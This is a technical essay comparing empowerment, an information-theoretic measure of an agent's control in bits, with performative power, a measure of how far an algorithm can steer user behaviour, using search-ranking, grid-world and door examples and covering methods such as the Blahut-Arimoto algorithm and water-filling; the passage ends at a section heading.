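# Empowerment and performative power: channel capacity compared with the measured steering of populations

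## Two ways to measure influence

Empowerment and performative power are numerical measures of how much influence an agent, a company or a piece of software has over what happens around it. Empowerment comes from research on artificial life and robotics and is measured in bits. Performative power comes from machine learning and the study of competition between firms, and is measured in the units of the behaviour being studied, such as clicks or minutes of viewing. Both measure the causal influence a system could exert, whether or not it does, but they can give very different results for the same system.

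Suppose a search engine has two results to show and can put either one on top. Empowerment is a kind of measure of how much information users' clicks carry about the order the engine chose, which determines how well an observer who sees only the clicks can work out that order. Performative power captures the sort of quantity a shop owner would worry about, such as how many clicks would go elsewhere if her link dropped from first place to second.

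*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) provides real figures for the shop owner. Volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random. When it swapped the top two ordinary results on Google, the average click rate of the result that Google had ranked first fell from 43% to 24%. That drop of 19 percentage points is a lot of traffic to move by exchanging two links. The observer, however, learns little from one person's click about which order that person saw. If she initially thought both orders equally likely, a click on the result that Google had ranked first should raise her probability for Google's own order to 64%, and a click elsewhere should lower it to 43%.

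### Information in bits

The observer's side of the problem belongs to information theory, which began with Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Its basic quantity is entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. For an outcome X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

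A channel is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. On the search page the input is the order of the results and the output is the click. Mutual information is the number of bits, on average, by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The formula gives the same number with X and Y exchanged, so it also covers the observer, who reasons backwards from click to order.

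Suppose that nine people in ten click whichever result is on top and the tenth clicks the other. If the engine picks the order by tossing a fair coin, clicks split evenly between the two links, so their entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the order reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the order and the click is 0.53 bits. If the engine instead uses one order nine times in ten, clicks split 82 to 18, their entropy is 0.68 bits, and the mutual information drops to 0.21 bits. If the engine never changes the order, the mutual information is zero. People respond to the order in the same way in all three cases, so the mutual information changes only because the engine uses the two orders at different rates.

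Channel capacity removes the dependence on habits. It is the largest mutual information obtainable by any way of choosing the inputs:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

In the example, the even split is the best choice, so the capacity is 0.53 bits, and it stays at 0.53 bits even for an engine that never changes the order. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) explain in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that mutual information depends on both the channel and the distribution of inputs, while capacity depends only on the channel. The capacity would be one bit if everyone clicked the top link, and zero if people ignored the order.

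Engineers care about capacity because it is the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably. A search engine used to send messages to an observer through its users' clicks could transmit slightly more than one yes-or-no answer for every two searches, given a good code and a long run of searches. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings.

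### Changing the order and merely seeing it change

None of these formulas alone distinguishes causation from correlation. Suppose half the people on a shopping site want shop A, half want shop B, and everyone clicks the shop they want, wherever it is ranked. The engine guesses which shop each person wants, is right 80% of the time, and puts its guess on top. In the engine's logs, shop A gets 80% of the clicks when it is on top and 20% when it isn't, which comes to 0.28 bits of mutual information between order and click. But the order has no effect on what anyone clicks, and the two are correlated only because both depend on what the person wants.

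One can find this out by intervening, which here means setting the order independently of the person and recording the clicks. In the example, shop A then gets half the clicks in either position, and the 0.28 bits drop to zero. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) base the measure on this kind of intervention, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The probabilities that define the channel must be those that result when someone sets the action. Ordinary records of actions and sensor readings are enough only if one can rule out a common cause and any influence of the reading on the action. This condition is easy to meet in a simulated maze but hard to meet on a commercial website.

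Performative power expresses the same causal idea in terms of potential outcomes, which statisticians also use for medical trials. A potential outcome is what a person's data would be if a given action were taken. On the search page, the two potential outcomes are the click a person would make under the present order and the click she would make under the swapped one. Nobody can observe both, so Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors randomly assigned an arrangement to each search and compared the groups. The comparison is sound only if a rearranged page does not alter how people behave on their next search, which is one reason they kept their changes small.

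The difference between the two groups estimates an average treatment effect, which is the average outcome for everyone under one action minus their average outcome under another. For clicks on Google's first result, the estimated effect is 24% minus 43%, or minus 19 percentage points.

The average treatment effect can miss changes in individual behaviour. Suppose six of ten people click link A under the present order and four click link B. After the links swap places, two of the six switch to B and two of the four switch to A. Link A still gets six clicks, so the average treatment effect is zero, although four people have changed what they do. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) takes the distance between each person's two outcomes before averaging, so its measure includes those four changes. The paper describes this measure as a generalisation of the average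 treatment effect. However, an experiment that shows each person only one page cannot observe the four switches directly.

The total variation distance compares whole distributions. It is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, and it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose 50% of people click A, 20% click B and 30% leave under one order, and the figures are 30%, 45% and 25% under the other. The event with the largest change is a click on B, so the distance is 0.25. Half the sum of the absolute changes gives the same number. For the Google swap, the distance is 0.19 if we record only whether the person clicked the first result. For the ten people above, it is zero because the totals are the same before and after.

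With two actions to choose from, total variation distance and channel capacity agree at the extremes. Both are 0 when the outcome doesn't depend on the action, and a distance of 1 means a capacity of 1 bit. Between those extremes they can differ. In the example where nine people in ten click the top link, the distance is 0.8 and the capacity is 0.53 bits.

### Predictions that change what they predict

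In "performative power", "performative" refers to predictions that influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. A video service predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Predictions that a patient will return after discharge can instead prevent that outcome, because a high-risk flag can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital.

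Economists were arguing about this long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern held that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be correct after people react to it. Suppose a traffic service publishes the share of drivers it expects on a bridge, and the share who actually turn up is 80% minus six tenths of the forecast. A forecast of 20% brings 68% of drivers to the bridge, a forecast of 80% brings 32%, and a forecast of 50% brings exactly 50%. A self-consistent forecast like the last one always exists if the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in behaviour. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo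 (2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but also showed that such predictions are often undesirable.

The bridge example shows that a forecaster's accuracy doesn't measure its influence, so influence needs a separate measure. A service that publishes 50% every day has a perfect record and looks like a passive observer of the traffic, but it could move the share of drivers on the bridge anywhere from 20% to 80% by changing its forecast.

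Ordinary supervised learning takes the data as given and looks for the model that fits best. In performative prediction, the branch of machine learning that grew out of these cases, each model has its own distribution of outcomes, which arises after someone deploys it. This distribution is usually written D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, and the function D is called the distribution map. For the bridge, D(20%) puts 68% of drivers on the bridge and D(80%) puts 32% there, so the total variation distance between them is 0.36. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in the basic version have no memory and react to every model as if it were the first. This is a simplification, since drivers who have been misled for a month may stop listening.

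Deploying a model is thus an action, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats it as an intervention in Pearl's sense, which empowerment also requires. A distribution map gives the probability of each outcome for each model, so it is a channel with the model as input and people's data as output. Empowerment and performative power can therefore both start from the distribution map. They differ in how they reduce it to a single number and in whose view of the outcome counts.

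### Where the measures come from

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a general-purpose motive for artificial creatures. Designers of adaptive systems normally write a separate utility function, a formula for what the system should prefer, for every task. The three researchers noticed that very different goals involve having more options. Money lets a person do more things, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and good Othello players look for board positions that leave them many moves. They summed up their proposal with the advice to "keep your options open" in a paper in the 2005 conference volume *Advances in Artificial Life*.

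They also decided to count only effects that the agent can perceive. A companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. This restriction makes good sense for a creature choosing where to go next, but it could leave out much of what an outsider wants to know about a company whose software affects people in ways that the company never records.

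Competition authorities usually begin by defining a market and then ask how much of it a firm controls. This is difficult for online platforms that serve viewers, creators and advertisers at once, so Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed measuring performative power, which is how much a platform's algorithm can change its users' behaviour. A similar question arose in the Google Shopping case, where much of the argument was about how many clicks a change of position in search results redirects. The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own comparison shopping service in those results, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024.

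Someone worried about the influence of AI systems might use either measure because neither requires knowing what a system is trying to achieve, which matters when its goals are disputed or hard to establish. Salge and colleagues present independence from any particular task as one of empowerment's main attractions. Hardt and colleagues similarly note that an investigator can measure a firm's performative power without knowing its objectives. Empowerment seems better suited to an agent that acts and senses the results, such as a robot. Performative power was designed for predictors that act on a population, such as a ranking algorithm or a credit score.

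Hardt and colleagues describe performative power as a firm's ability to steer a population. Calling that ability a capacity risks confusing it with Shannon's channel capacity, which is measured in bits and found by searching over all probability distributions over the available inputs. Performative power is the average distance between what people do now and what they would do if the firm acted differently, for the single action that makes this distance largest. A performative power of 0.19 for a search engine would mean that it could change 19 clicks in a hundred.

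## Empowerment as a channel capacity

The channel that Klyubin and colleagues used to define empowerment in 2005 runs from a whole sequence of actions to a single later sensor reading. For an agent starting in state r, its capacity is

Eₙ(r) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | r).

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, Sₙ is the sensor reading after the last of them, and p(a₁, …, aₙ) is the probability of each sequence of actions. The maximum is taken over all possible assignments of these probabilities. The original formula leaves out r, although the maps in the 2005 paper give each starting position its own value. Salge and colleagues later wrote out the state-dependent form.

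The channel comes from a simple model called the perception-action loop, which runs in discrete steps. At each step, the state of the world determines what the sensor reads, the agent picks an action in response, and the action and current state together determine the next state. To calculate empowerment, one cuts the link from sensor to action and lets the actions vary independently of everything else, so a robot that never moves can still have high empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare cutting this link to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

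### A grid and a switch

Suppose a robot stands on a large open grid. At each step it can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay put, and its sensor gives its exact position. Nothing random happens, so the robot's actions fully determine its final position, and the mutual information between the two is the entropy of that position. Entropy is largest when all the reachable cells are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells.

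Two steps allow 25 sequences, but these lead to only 13 different cells because many end in the same place ("up, stay" and "stay, up", for instance). Two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In a corner, where moving into a wall leaves the robot in place, the 25 sequences reach only 6 cells and empowerment falls to 2.58 bits.

The maximisation matters even here. If a robot on the open grid picked one of the 25 sequences at random, it would return to its starting cell five times in 25 but end two cells straight up only once in 25. Its actions and final position would then share 3.54 bits of information. To reach 3.70 bits, the robot must favour sequences that lead to the rarer destinations, so that it ends in each of the 13 cells equally often.

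Klyubin and colleagues give the number of cells an agent can reach in n steps on the open grid as 2n² + 2n + 1. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. That is nearly five times as many cells as it can reach in two steps, but only 2.23 more bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of cells.

Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose a lamp responds correctly to its two-way switch nine times in ten and does the opposite the tenth time. Both switch positions are still available, and the lamp can still end up on or off, but the lamp's state gives only 0.53 bits of information about the switch's position. This is mathematically the same channel as the search page on which nine people in ten click the top link.

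A lamp that always does the opposite of what the agent chooses has a capacity of one full bit. An agent that knows the wiring is reversed can control the lamp perfectly, but the capacity is the same if the agent doesn't know.

### Boxes and mazes

In their first experiment, Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on an infinite grid and calculated the agent's five-step empowerment from each cell around it. If the box is fixed, it blocks some paths, and empowerment drops from 5.93 bits far away to as little as 5.86 nearby, which corresponds to 58 reachable cells instead of 61. If the agent can push the box and its sensor includes the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits. The agent can still reach only 61 cells, but it can now produce about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's.

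The researchers then removed the box's position from the sensor, and the score went back to 5.93 bits everywhere. The agent still pushed the box around as before. Salge and colleagues point out that its actions lead to the same states of the world with either sensor, and only its ability to tell those states apart has changed. An empowerment figure therefore means little without a description of the sensor.

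The other experiment in that paper used a maze of 10 by 10 cells. Nothing in the maze is random, so each score translates directly into a number of cells.

| Steps | Lowest score in the maze (bits) | Highest score (bits) | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |

Cells with high ten-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. This is mildly surprising, because a ten-step calculation covers only part of the maze and average distance depends on all of it. Salge and colleagues caution that this relationship can't hold in general, since the world may be quite different just beyond the last step. Klyubin and colleagues describe a case where the two measures should disagree. If a predator lives in the maze, one can model being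 eaten as a state in which all actions have the same effect. Empowerment in that state is zero, so the predator lowers the empowerment of nearby cells without changing their average distances.

In the companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues searched for the sensor that would give an agent the most empowerment. A source at the centre of a grid emitted a signal that weakened with distance. The agent's sensor indicated which of up to 20 points around the agent had the strongest signal, and an evolutionary algorithm rearranged those points to raise four-step empowerment. Ten cells from the source, the best sensors reached 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 possible readings. For an agent starting 20 cells across and 20 cells up from the source, the best score was 2.81 bits. Although the algorithm did not directly reward either kind of information, the evolved sensors near the source captured the agent's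 position relative to it, while those far away captured only its direction.

### How far ahead to look and how much to sense

The horizon n has to be chosen, and a longer one is not always better. In a maze of 100 cells, once the agent has enough steps to get from any cell to any other, every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so a dead end scores the same as a crossroads. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found an almost uniform map like this at 32 steps in their grid world. They proposed summing empowerment over all horizons, with weights that shrink as the horizon grows. In their tests, the agents' performance depended on which horizon was chosen when only one was used, but hardly at all on how fast the weights shrank in the sum.

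A sensor that takes in too much causes the same problem. Suppose the robot on the small grid also records every action it takes. All 25 two-step sequences then produce different readings, so empowerment is log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, both in the open and in the corner. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do and perceive everything finds no place better than any other.

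Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its starting point. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the example of an agent with four moves on an infinite grid. If the agent starts from a known cell, the moves lead to four known cells and empowerment is 2 bits. If it could have started anywhere, its move cannot be inferred from its final position, and empowerment is zero. For agents with partial knowledge, Klyubin and colleagues defined contextual empowerment, which is the average of the capacities calculated for each situation the agent can recognise. Extra information about the starting point can raise this average but never lower it.

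### Acting blind and acting on feedback

In all these calculations the agent commits to a sequence of actions and carries it out regardless of what happens along the way, which engineers call open-loop control. The agent can lose a great deal by this in a noisy world, but it loses nothing in a world without randomness, because there it can foresee every reading.

For example, suppose the agent sets the unreliable switch to on or off, then gets a second turn in which it can set the switch again or leave it alone. If it doesn't look at the lamp first, it gains nothing from the second turn, since the lamp still ends up as intended nine times in ten. If it looks and tries again only when the lamp is wrong, it succeeds 99 times in 100, and the capacity from its intention to the final state of the lamp rises from 0.53 to 0.92 bits.

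In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra built a grid world with an area where the cells alternate like the squares of a chessboard. On half of them only left and right moves are safe, on the other half only up and down moves are, and a wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Moves also fail at random, so an agent that doesn't observe its position soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Open-loop empowerment, which assumes the agent doesn't observe between moves, fell inside this area as the researchers lengthened the action sequence from one step to six. An agent guided by it would stay in a safe corridor, although an agent that observes its position can cross the area freely.

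They also trained agents of both kinds in more ordinary grids with random pushes. In a four-room building, 25 cells on a side, agents without feedback could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different states (2.2 bits) in 25 steps, while agents with feedback could reach 45.9 (5.5 bits). The gap was smaller on a small open grid with six steps, where the figures were 2.7 and 5.8 states. These estimates partly reflect how well each kind of agent learned, but they count against Salge and colleagues' 2013 guess that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios.

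Feedback also complicates the definition. Once actions respond to readings, the mutual information between the two includes the influence of the readings on the actions, which is no part of the agent's power over the world. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, dealt with this by bringing in directed information,

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁),

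where the sum runs over the steps and Oᵢ is the agent's observation after its i-th action. Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations had already revealed. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all the policies the agent could follow, including those that react to what it observes.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) extended the formula to any window of actions and any window of observations in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They build on a result that splits the mutual information between actions and observations exactly into a flow from actions to observations and a flow from observations to actions. They call the maximum of the second flow plasticity, the degree to which observations can shape the agent. Lucas and Precup (2026) set out the open-loop, feedback and extended definitions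 side by side in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, so all three are still in use.

Scores from different definitions are not directly comparable. The feedback version uses directed information, which counts every observation along the way, while the 2005 formula counts only the last. On the open grid, the robot's 25 two-step sequences trace 25 different paths, so the feedback version gives 4.64 bits and the 2005 formula gives 3.70, even though feedback doesn't help a robot whose moves never fail.

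### Moving toward higher scores

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general-purpose motive, which psychologists would call an intrinsic motivation, like curiosity. The usual method is to score every state and have the agent move to the neighbouring state with the highest score.

A robot that looks two steps ahead scores 2.58 bits in the corner of the grid. From the next cell along the wall it could reach 8 cells, which is 3 bits, so it moves there. Its next step takes it away from the wall to a cell that scores 3.46 bits, and two more steps raise the score to 3.58 and then 3.70, at a cell two cells from both walls. Every cell further in also scores 3.70, so moving further doesn't raise the robot's score.

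The maximising distribution serves only to calculate these scores. In the corner, it gives each of the six reachable cells, including the corner itself, a probability of one in six. A robot that acted on it would visit all six cells equally often and show no preference for the open floor. Schneider and colleagues distinguish a capacity-achieving policy, which follows the maximising distribution, from a capacity-maximising policy, which seeks out states with high scores. They trained agents on each policy in a grid world, then gave them goals to find. Both kinds learned to reach the goals from less experience than agents with no prior training, and the capacity-maximising agents did better of the two. The prior training helped most with simple learning algorithms and brought no clear improvement with PPO, a more advanced one.

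The 2014 study by Salge and colleagues shows how much behaviour the recipe can produce. Its agents lived in a small three-dimensional world of earth blocks, modelled on the game *Minecraft*, and could pick up and place blocks. At each turn, an agent simulated every action it could take. From each resulting state, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions, counted the different locations they led to, and used the logarithm of that count as the action's score. It then chose the action with the highest score.

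Agents that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and built staircases with the blocks they removed. Flying agents cleared blocks away. In another world, a stream of lava cut the climbing agent off from most of the map. The agent was not given the goal of crossing or staying alive, but it usually built a bridge within 50 turns. It also avoided the lava, because a dead agent's actions change nothing and its empowerment is zero.

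Agents that couldn't climb mostly stayed where they were, because digging down would have trapped them underground and lowered their empowerment. But their empowerment on the surface counted all the underground places they could have reached by digging, so part of it consisted of options they would never use.

### Is this a measure of control?

The argument for calling this quantity control starts with what an agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues argue that an agent has no control over its world if it can take a hundred different actions but always perceives the same result. If it can reliably produce two results that it can tell apart, it has two options. They support the next premise, that having more options means having more control, with examples of money, rank and Othello. Channel capacity extends the count of options to noisy worlds, where outcomes overlap and an option may add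 only a fraction of a bit.

The premise about perception is harder to apply than it looks, because someone has to decide what counts as a different result. In their companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues discuss a person who can turn the page of a book with either hand. The person has one option if only the visible page counts, and two if feeling which hand is moving also counts. Klyubin and colleagues count results as different if the agent's sensors register the difference. That is a natural answer for an animal with a given set of senses, but the designers of an artificial system can connect or disconnect its sensors at will, so the amount of control it has is partly a design decision.

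Having options also doesn't guarantee control. As the lamp with reversed wiring shows, capacity measures what someone who knew the channel could do with it. Gregor and colleagues object that an option is useless to an agent that can't learn to take it, and they count only the options their agents have learned to carry out. On that view, the capacity in the 2005 definition is an upper limit on control, and a real agent may have much less.

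A more basic objection is that no goal or value enters the calculation. All 13 cells on the grid count the same, even if one holds the only food. Klyubin and colleagues accept this. In their example, an animal in total darkness can produce a flash that its eyes can see, and selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash whether or not they helped the animal. Salge and colleagues likewise concede that an agent driven by empowerment will not seek a goal in a state with low empowerment.

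The reply is that empowerment was meant to be general, and a measure that took account of food would need a new definition for every species and every robot. Klyubin and colleagues expect more specific goals to be added to empowerment, or to develop out of it. The staircases and the bridge give this some support, since a single rule produced sensible behaviour in quite different bodies. The larger hypothesis, that evolution has made animals behave as if they were maximising empowerment, has much less support, and Salge and colleagues say the work so far does not settle it.

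As a defence of a motive for agents with nothing in particular to do, the reply seems to me too strong to dismiss.

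## How empowerment is computed and estimated

Computing an agent's empowerment in a given state requires the probability of each outcome for each action. In a simulated maze, these probabilities come from the program's rules. For a real robot, engineers have to write a model of the machine or learn one from records of its actions and their outcomes. A model of a single step is enough, since applying it n times gives the outcomes of any sequence of n actions.

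If nothing is random, empowerment can be computed by counting the distinct states an agent can reach, such as the 13 cells that the robot on the open grid can reach in two steps. When there are too many action sequences to try, researchers can count the distinct destinations reached by a random sample of them, as Salge and colleagues did for their block-building agents. The sample may miss some destinations, but every destination it includes is reachable, so the count is never too high.

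Counting stops working when different actions can lead to the same outcome by chance. One then has to carry out the maximisation itself.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Arimoto and Blahut independently published the standard method in 1972. It gives each action a weight, which is the probability of choosing it, and improves the weights in rounds:

1. Start with equal weights w(a).
2. Calculate how often each outcome s would occur under these weights, p(s) = Σ w(a) p(s|a).
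3. For each action, calculate how much its outcomes differ from that overall mix, D(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].
4. Multiply each weight by 2 to the power D(a), rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

D(a) is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if an action's outcomes have the same distribution as the overall mix, and large if the action produces something that the others rarely do. The average of D(a) over the actions, using their current weights, is the mutual information, which can't exceed the capacity. The largest D(a) is never below the capacity.

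Suppose a push opens a door half the time, and the door never opens without one. With equal weights, the door opens a quarter of the time. D is 0.208 bits for pushing and 0.415 bits for doing nothing. Doing nothing is more distinctive because it always leaves the door shut. The average is 0.311 bits. Step 4 multiplies the weight on pushing by 1.155 and the weight on doing nothing by 1.333. After rescaling, the weight on pushing falls to 0.464.

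| Round | Weight on pushing | Mutual information (bits) | Upper bound on capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.311 | 0.415 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.317 | 0.381 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.320 | 0.359 |
| 4 | 0.426 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At a weight of 0.4, D is 0.322 bits for both actions, so step 4 no longer changes anything and the algorithm has found the capacity. If it stops earlier, the last two columns give a bound on the remaining error. The guarantee for the weights is weaker. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) recounts that the information theorist Csiszár could prove that they converge but not how fast. This doesn't matter much for empowerment, which needs only the capacity.

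The algorithm is also quick for a small channel. With m actions, the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as log(m)/t. Fasoulakis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, proved that the algorithm gets within a small fixed distance of the capacity at a much faster, exponential rate. In a world without randomness, one round is enough. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, show that the first update divides each sequence's weight by the number of sequences that end in the same place. On the open grid, this makes all 13 cells equally likely, as the maximum requires.

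Skipping the rounds and keeping equal weights can severely underestimate empowerment, although the error in the door example would be only 0.011 bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example in which an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Equal weights give 0.08 bits, while the capacity is one full bit. Longer sequences make this worse. In another of the paper's examples, an agent starts with two actions that have different results, but most longer sequences end in a trap. Over five steps, its effective number of options falls from 2 to 1.14 with equal weights but stays at 2 with the optimal weights.

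The main difficulty is the number of action sequences, because the algorithm needs a weight for each one. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) gives the rule that each further step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions. An agent with five actions therefore has 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 9.8 million of ten. Jung and colleagues reduced the number of steps by holding each action for several ticks of the simulation. Such shortcuts exclude some of the available sequences, so they can lower the computed empowerment but never raise it.

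### Continuous systems and the choice of noise

If a robot can slide a block to any point on a rail one metre long, and its sensor reads the position exactly, it could encode a text of any length in the decimal places of a single position, so the capacity is infinite. Daubt and Redder (2026) point out in *C-STEP* that empowerment is infinite in every state of a continuous system without noise, so it can't be used to compare states. A finite list of actions doesn't solve the problem. As Jung and colleagues note, if each action leads to a slightly different state, every state gets the maximum score, the logarithm of the number of actions.

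The modeller therefore has to choose how finely the sensor distinguishes states, or how much noise to add. Empowerment is 6.64 bits if the sensor reads the block's position to the nearest centimetre (100 possible readings) and 9.97 bits if it reads to the nearest millimetre (1,000 possible readings).

A finer sensor raises all scores equally, and so preserves their order, only if the agent controls the same number of dimensions everywhere. A square tray five centimetres on a side, on which the robot can put the block anywhere, offers 25 positions at one-centimetre resolution, while the rail offers 100. At one-millimetre resolution, the tray offers 2,500 and the rail 1,000. A robot that prefers the higher score would therefore choose the rail with the coarse sensor and the tray with the fine one.

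In Jung and colleagues' method for noisy outcomes, each action sequence leads to a Gaussian distribution of states around a predicted result. The computer draws 200 random states from each distribution, calculates how likely each state would be under every other sequence, and uses the averages in place of the exact D(a). Because each sequence is compared with every other, the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of sequences. With 125 sequences, estimating the empowerment of a single state requires about three million of these probabilities.

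The method was tested on three simulated balancing tasks, with empowerment as the agent's only guide. The agent swung up a pendulum and kept it upright, almost exactly as a controller designed for that goal would. It also kept a bicycle from falling over from a wide range of starting positions, and brought a two-link gymnast into a handstand.

These results are impressive for a rule that includes nothing about balance, but the designers also used their knowledge of the tasks. They picked the horizon for each task by finding the shortest one that produced the desired effect, and they gave the gymnast a ready-made balancing action for use near the handstand. They also report that they found no better way to set the noise than trial and error. With too little noise, all states score close to the maximum, and with too much, the effects of different actions become hard to tell apart.

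Daubt and Redder score each state by the logarithm of the volume of states that the agent can reach from it without a collision, so they don't have to choose a noise level. When noise is small and the same in every state, this score differs from the channel capacity only by a constant. The score ranks states but isn't a number of bits, since changing from metres to centimetres changes every score. They multiplied a simulated drone's reward for approaching its target by this score. In their safest setting, the trained drone succeeded on 99% of 100 maps, compared with 82% for a drone trained on the ordinary reward.

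### Errors from models and samples

An error in the model changes the computed empowerment. If the model gives the push a 90% chance of opening the door when the true chance is 50%, the computed capacity is 0.763 bits, more than twice the true value. Jung and colleagues also ran their pendulum with a model learned from experience. To predict several steps ahead, they used the most likely result of each step as the starting point of the next, ignoring the uncertainty in between. They say that this tends to understate the spread of the final state. Understating the spread makes actions look easier to tell apart than they are. They judged the error negligible over the few steps they used, but it would presumably grow with the horizon.

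Too little data also tends to push the estimate up. For example, if the wind opens a door half the time whatever the agent does, the agent's true empowerment over the door is zero. If an experimenter tries each of two actions once, the results have an even chance of differing, and a model fitted to them would then give an empowerment of one bit. The average estimate is therefore half a bit. With ten trials of each action, it is still about 0.04 bits.

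Random error can also change what an agent does. Jung and colleagues' bicycle fell over from one starting position but stayed up from its mirror image. When they repeated the run with more random draws, it stayed up from both.

### Water-filling

For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the capacity has a formula and needs no random draws. In such a system each action shifts the state in proportion to its size, and one can break the effect into independent directions. The agent has a limited budget P for the average squared size of its actions, without which the capacity would again be infinite. If direction i receives a share pᵢ of the budget, the capacity is the largest value of

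Σ ½ log₂(1 + pᵢ/nᵢ), with Σ pᵢ = P,

where nᵢ is the noise in that direction divided by the square of how strongly actions move the state along it. The best shares are pᵢ = μ − nᵢ wherever this is positive and zero elsewhere, with μ set so that the shares add up to P. Engineers call this water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor until the surface is level at μ.

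For example, take two directions with n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 3, and a budget of 4. The water level is 4, so the directions get 3 and 1, and the capacity is 1.21 bits. An even split would give 1.16 bits. With a budget of 1, the water level is 2, which is below n₂, so the first direction gets the whole budget and the capacity is 0.5 bits.

Robot dynamics are nonlinear, so researchers use a linear approximation. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) calculate how very small actions would change the future state of a system otherwise left to itself. They then add sensor noise, limit the total power of the actions and apply water-filling.

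The calculation extends to groups if the other agents' actions are treated as additional noise. Each agent in turn recalculates its best shares against the current behaviour of the rest, until none can gain by changing. When two pendulums joined by a tendon were each controlled to maximise their own empowerment, one came to dominate if their strengths were unequal, and they cooperated if their strengths were similar. A simulated flock of 125 agents lost its usual common direction and split into two bands heading opposite ways.

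The approximation holds only for small actions. It would miss a wall that the robot could reach with a hard push but doesn't touch when left alone. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the response around a planned series of actions and adjust the plan to raise the score. A simulated one-legged hopper controlled this way got up after a fall and settled into a stable crouch, while the older method gave wildly fluctuating scores and failed to stabilise it. The new score is a maximum over plans as well as over the variation around each plan, so it can't be compared directly with the older one.

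Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, kept a nonlinear model but treated the overall mix of outcomes as Gaussian too, which let them replace the random draws with a formula. The upright position again scored highest in their pendulum test. However, a single Gaussian can't represent two separate clusters of outcomes, such as going left or right around an obstacle.

### Lower bounds learned from experience

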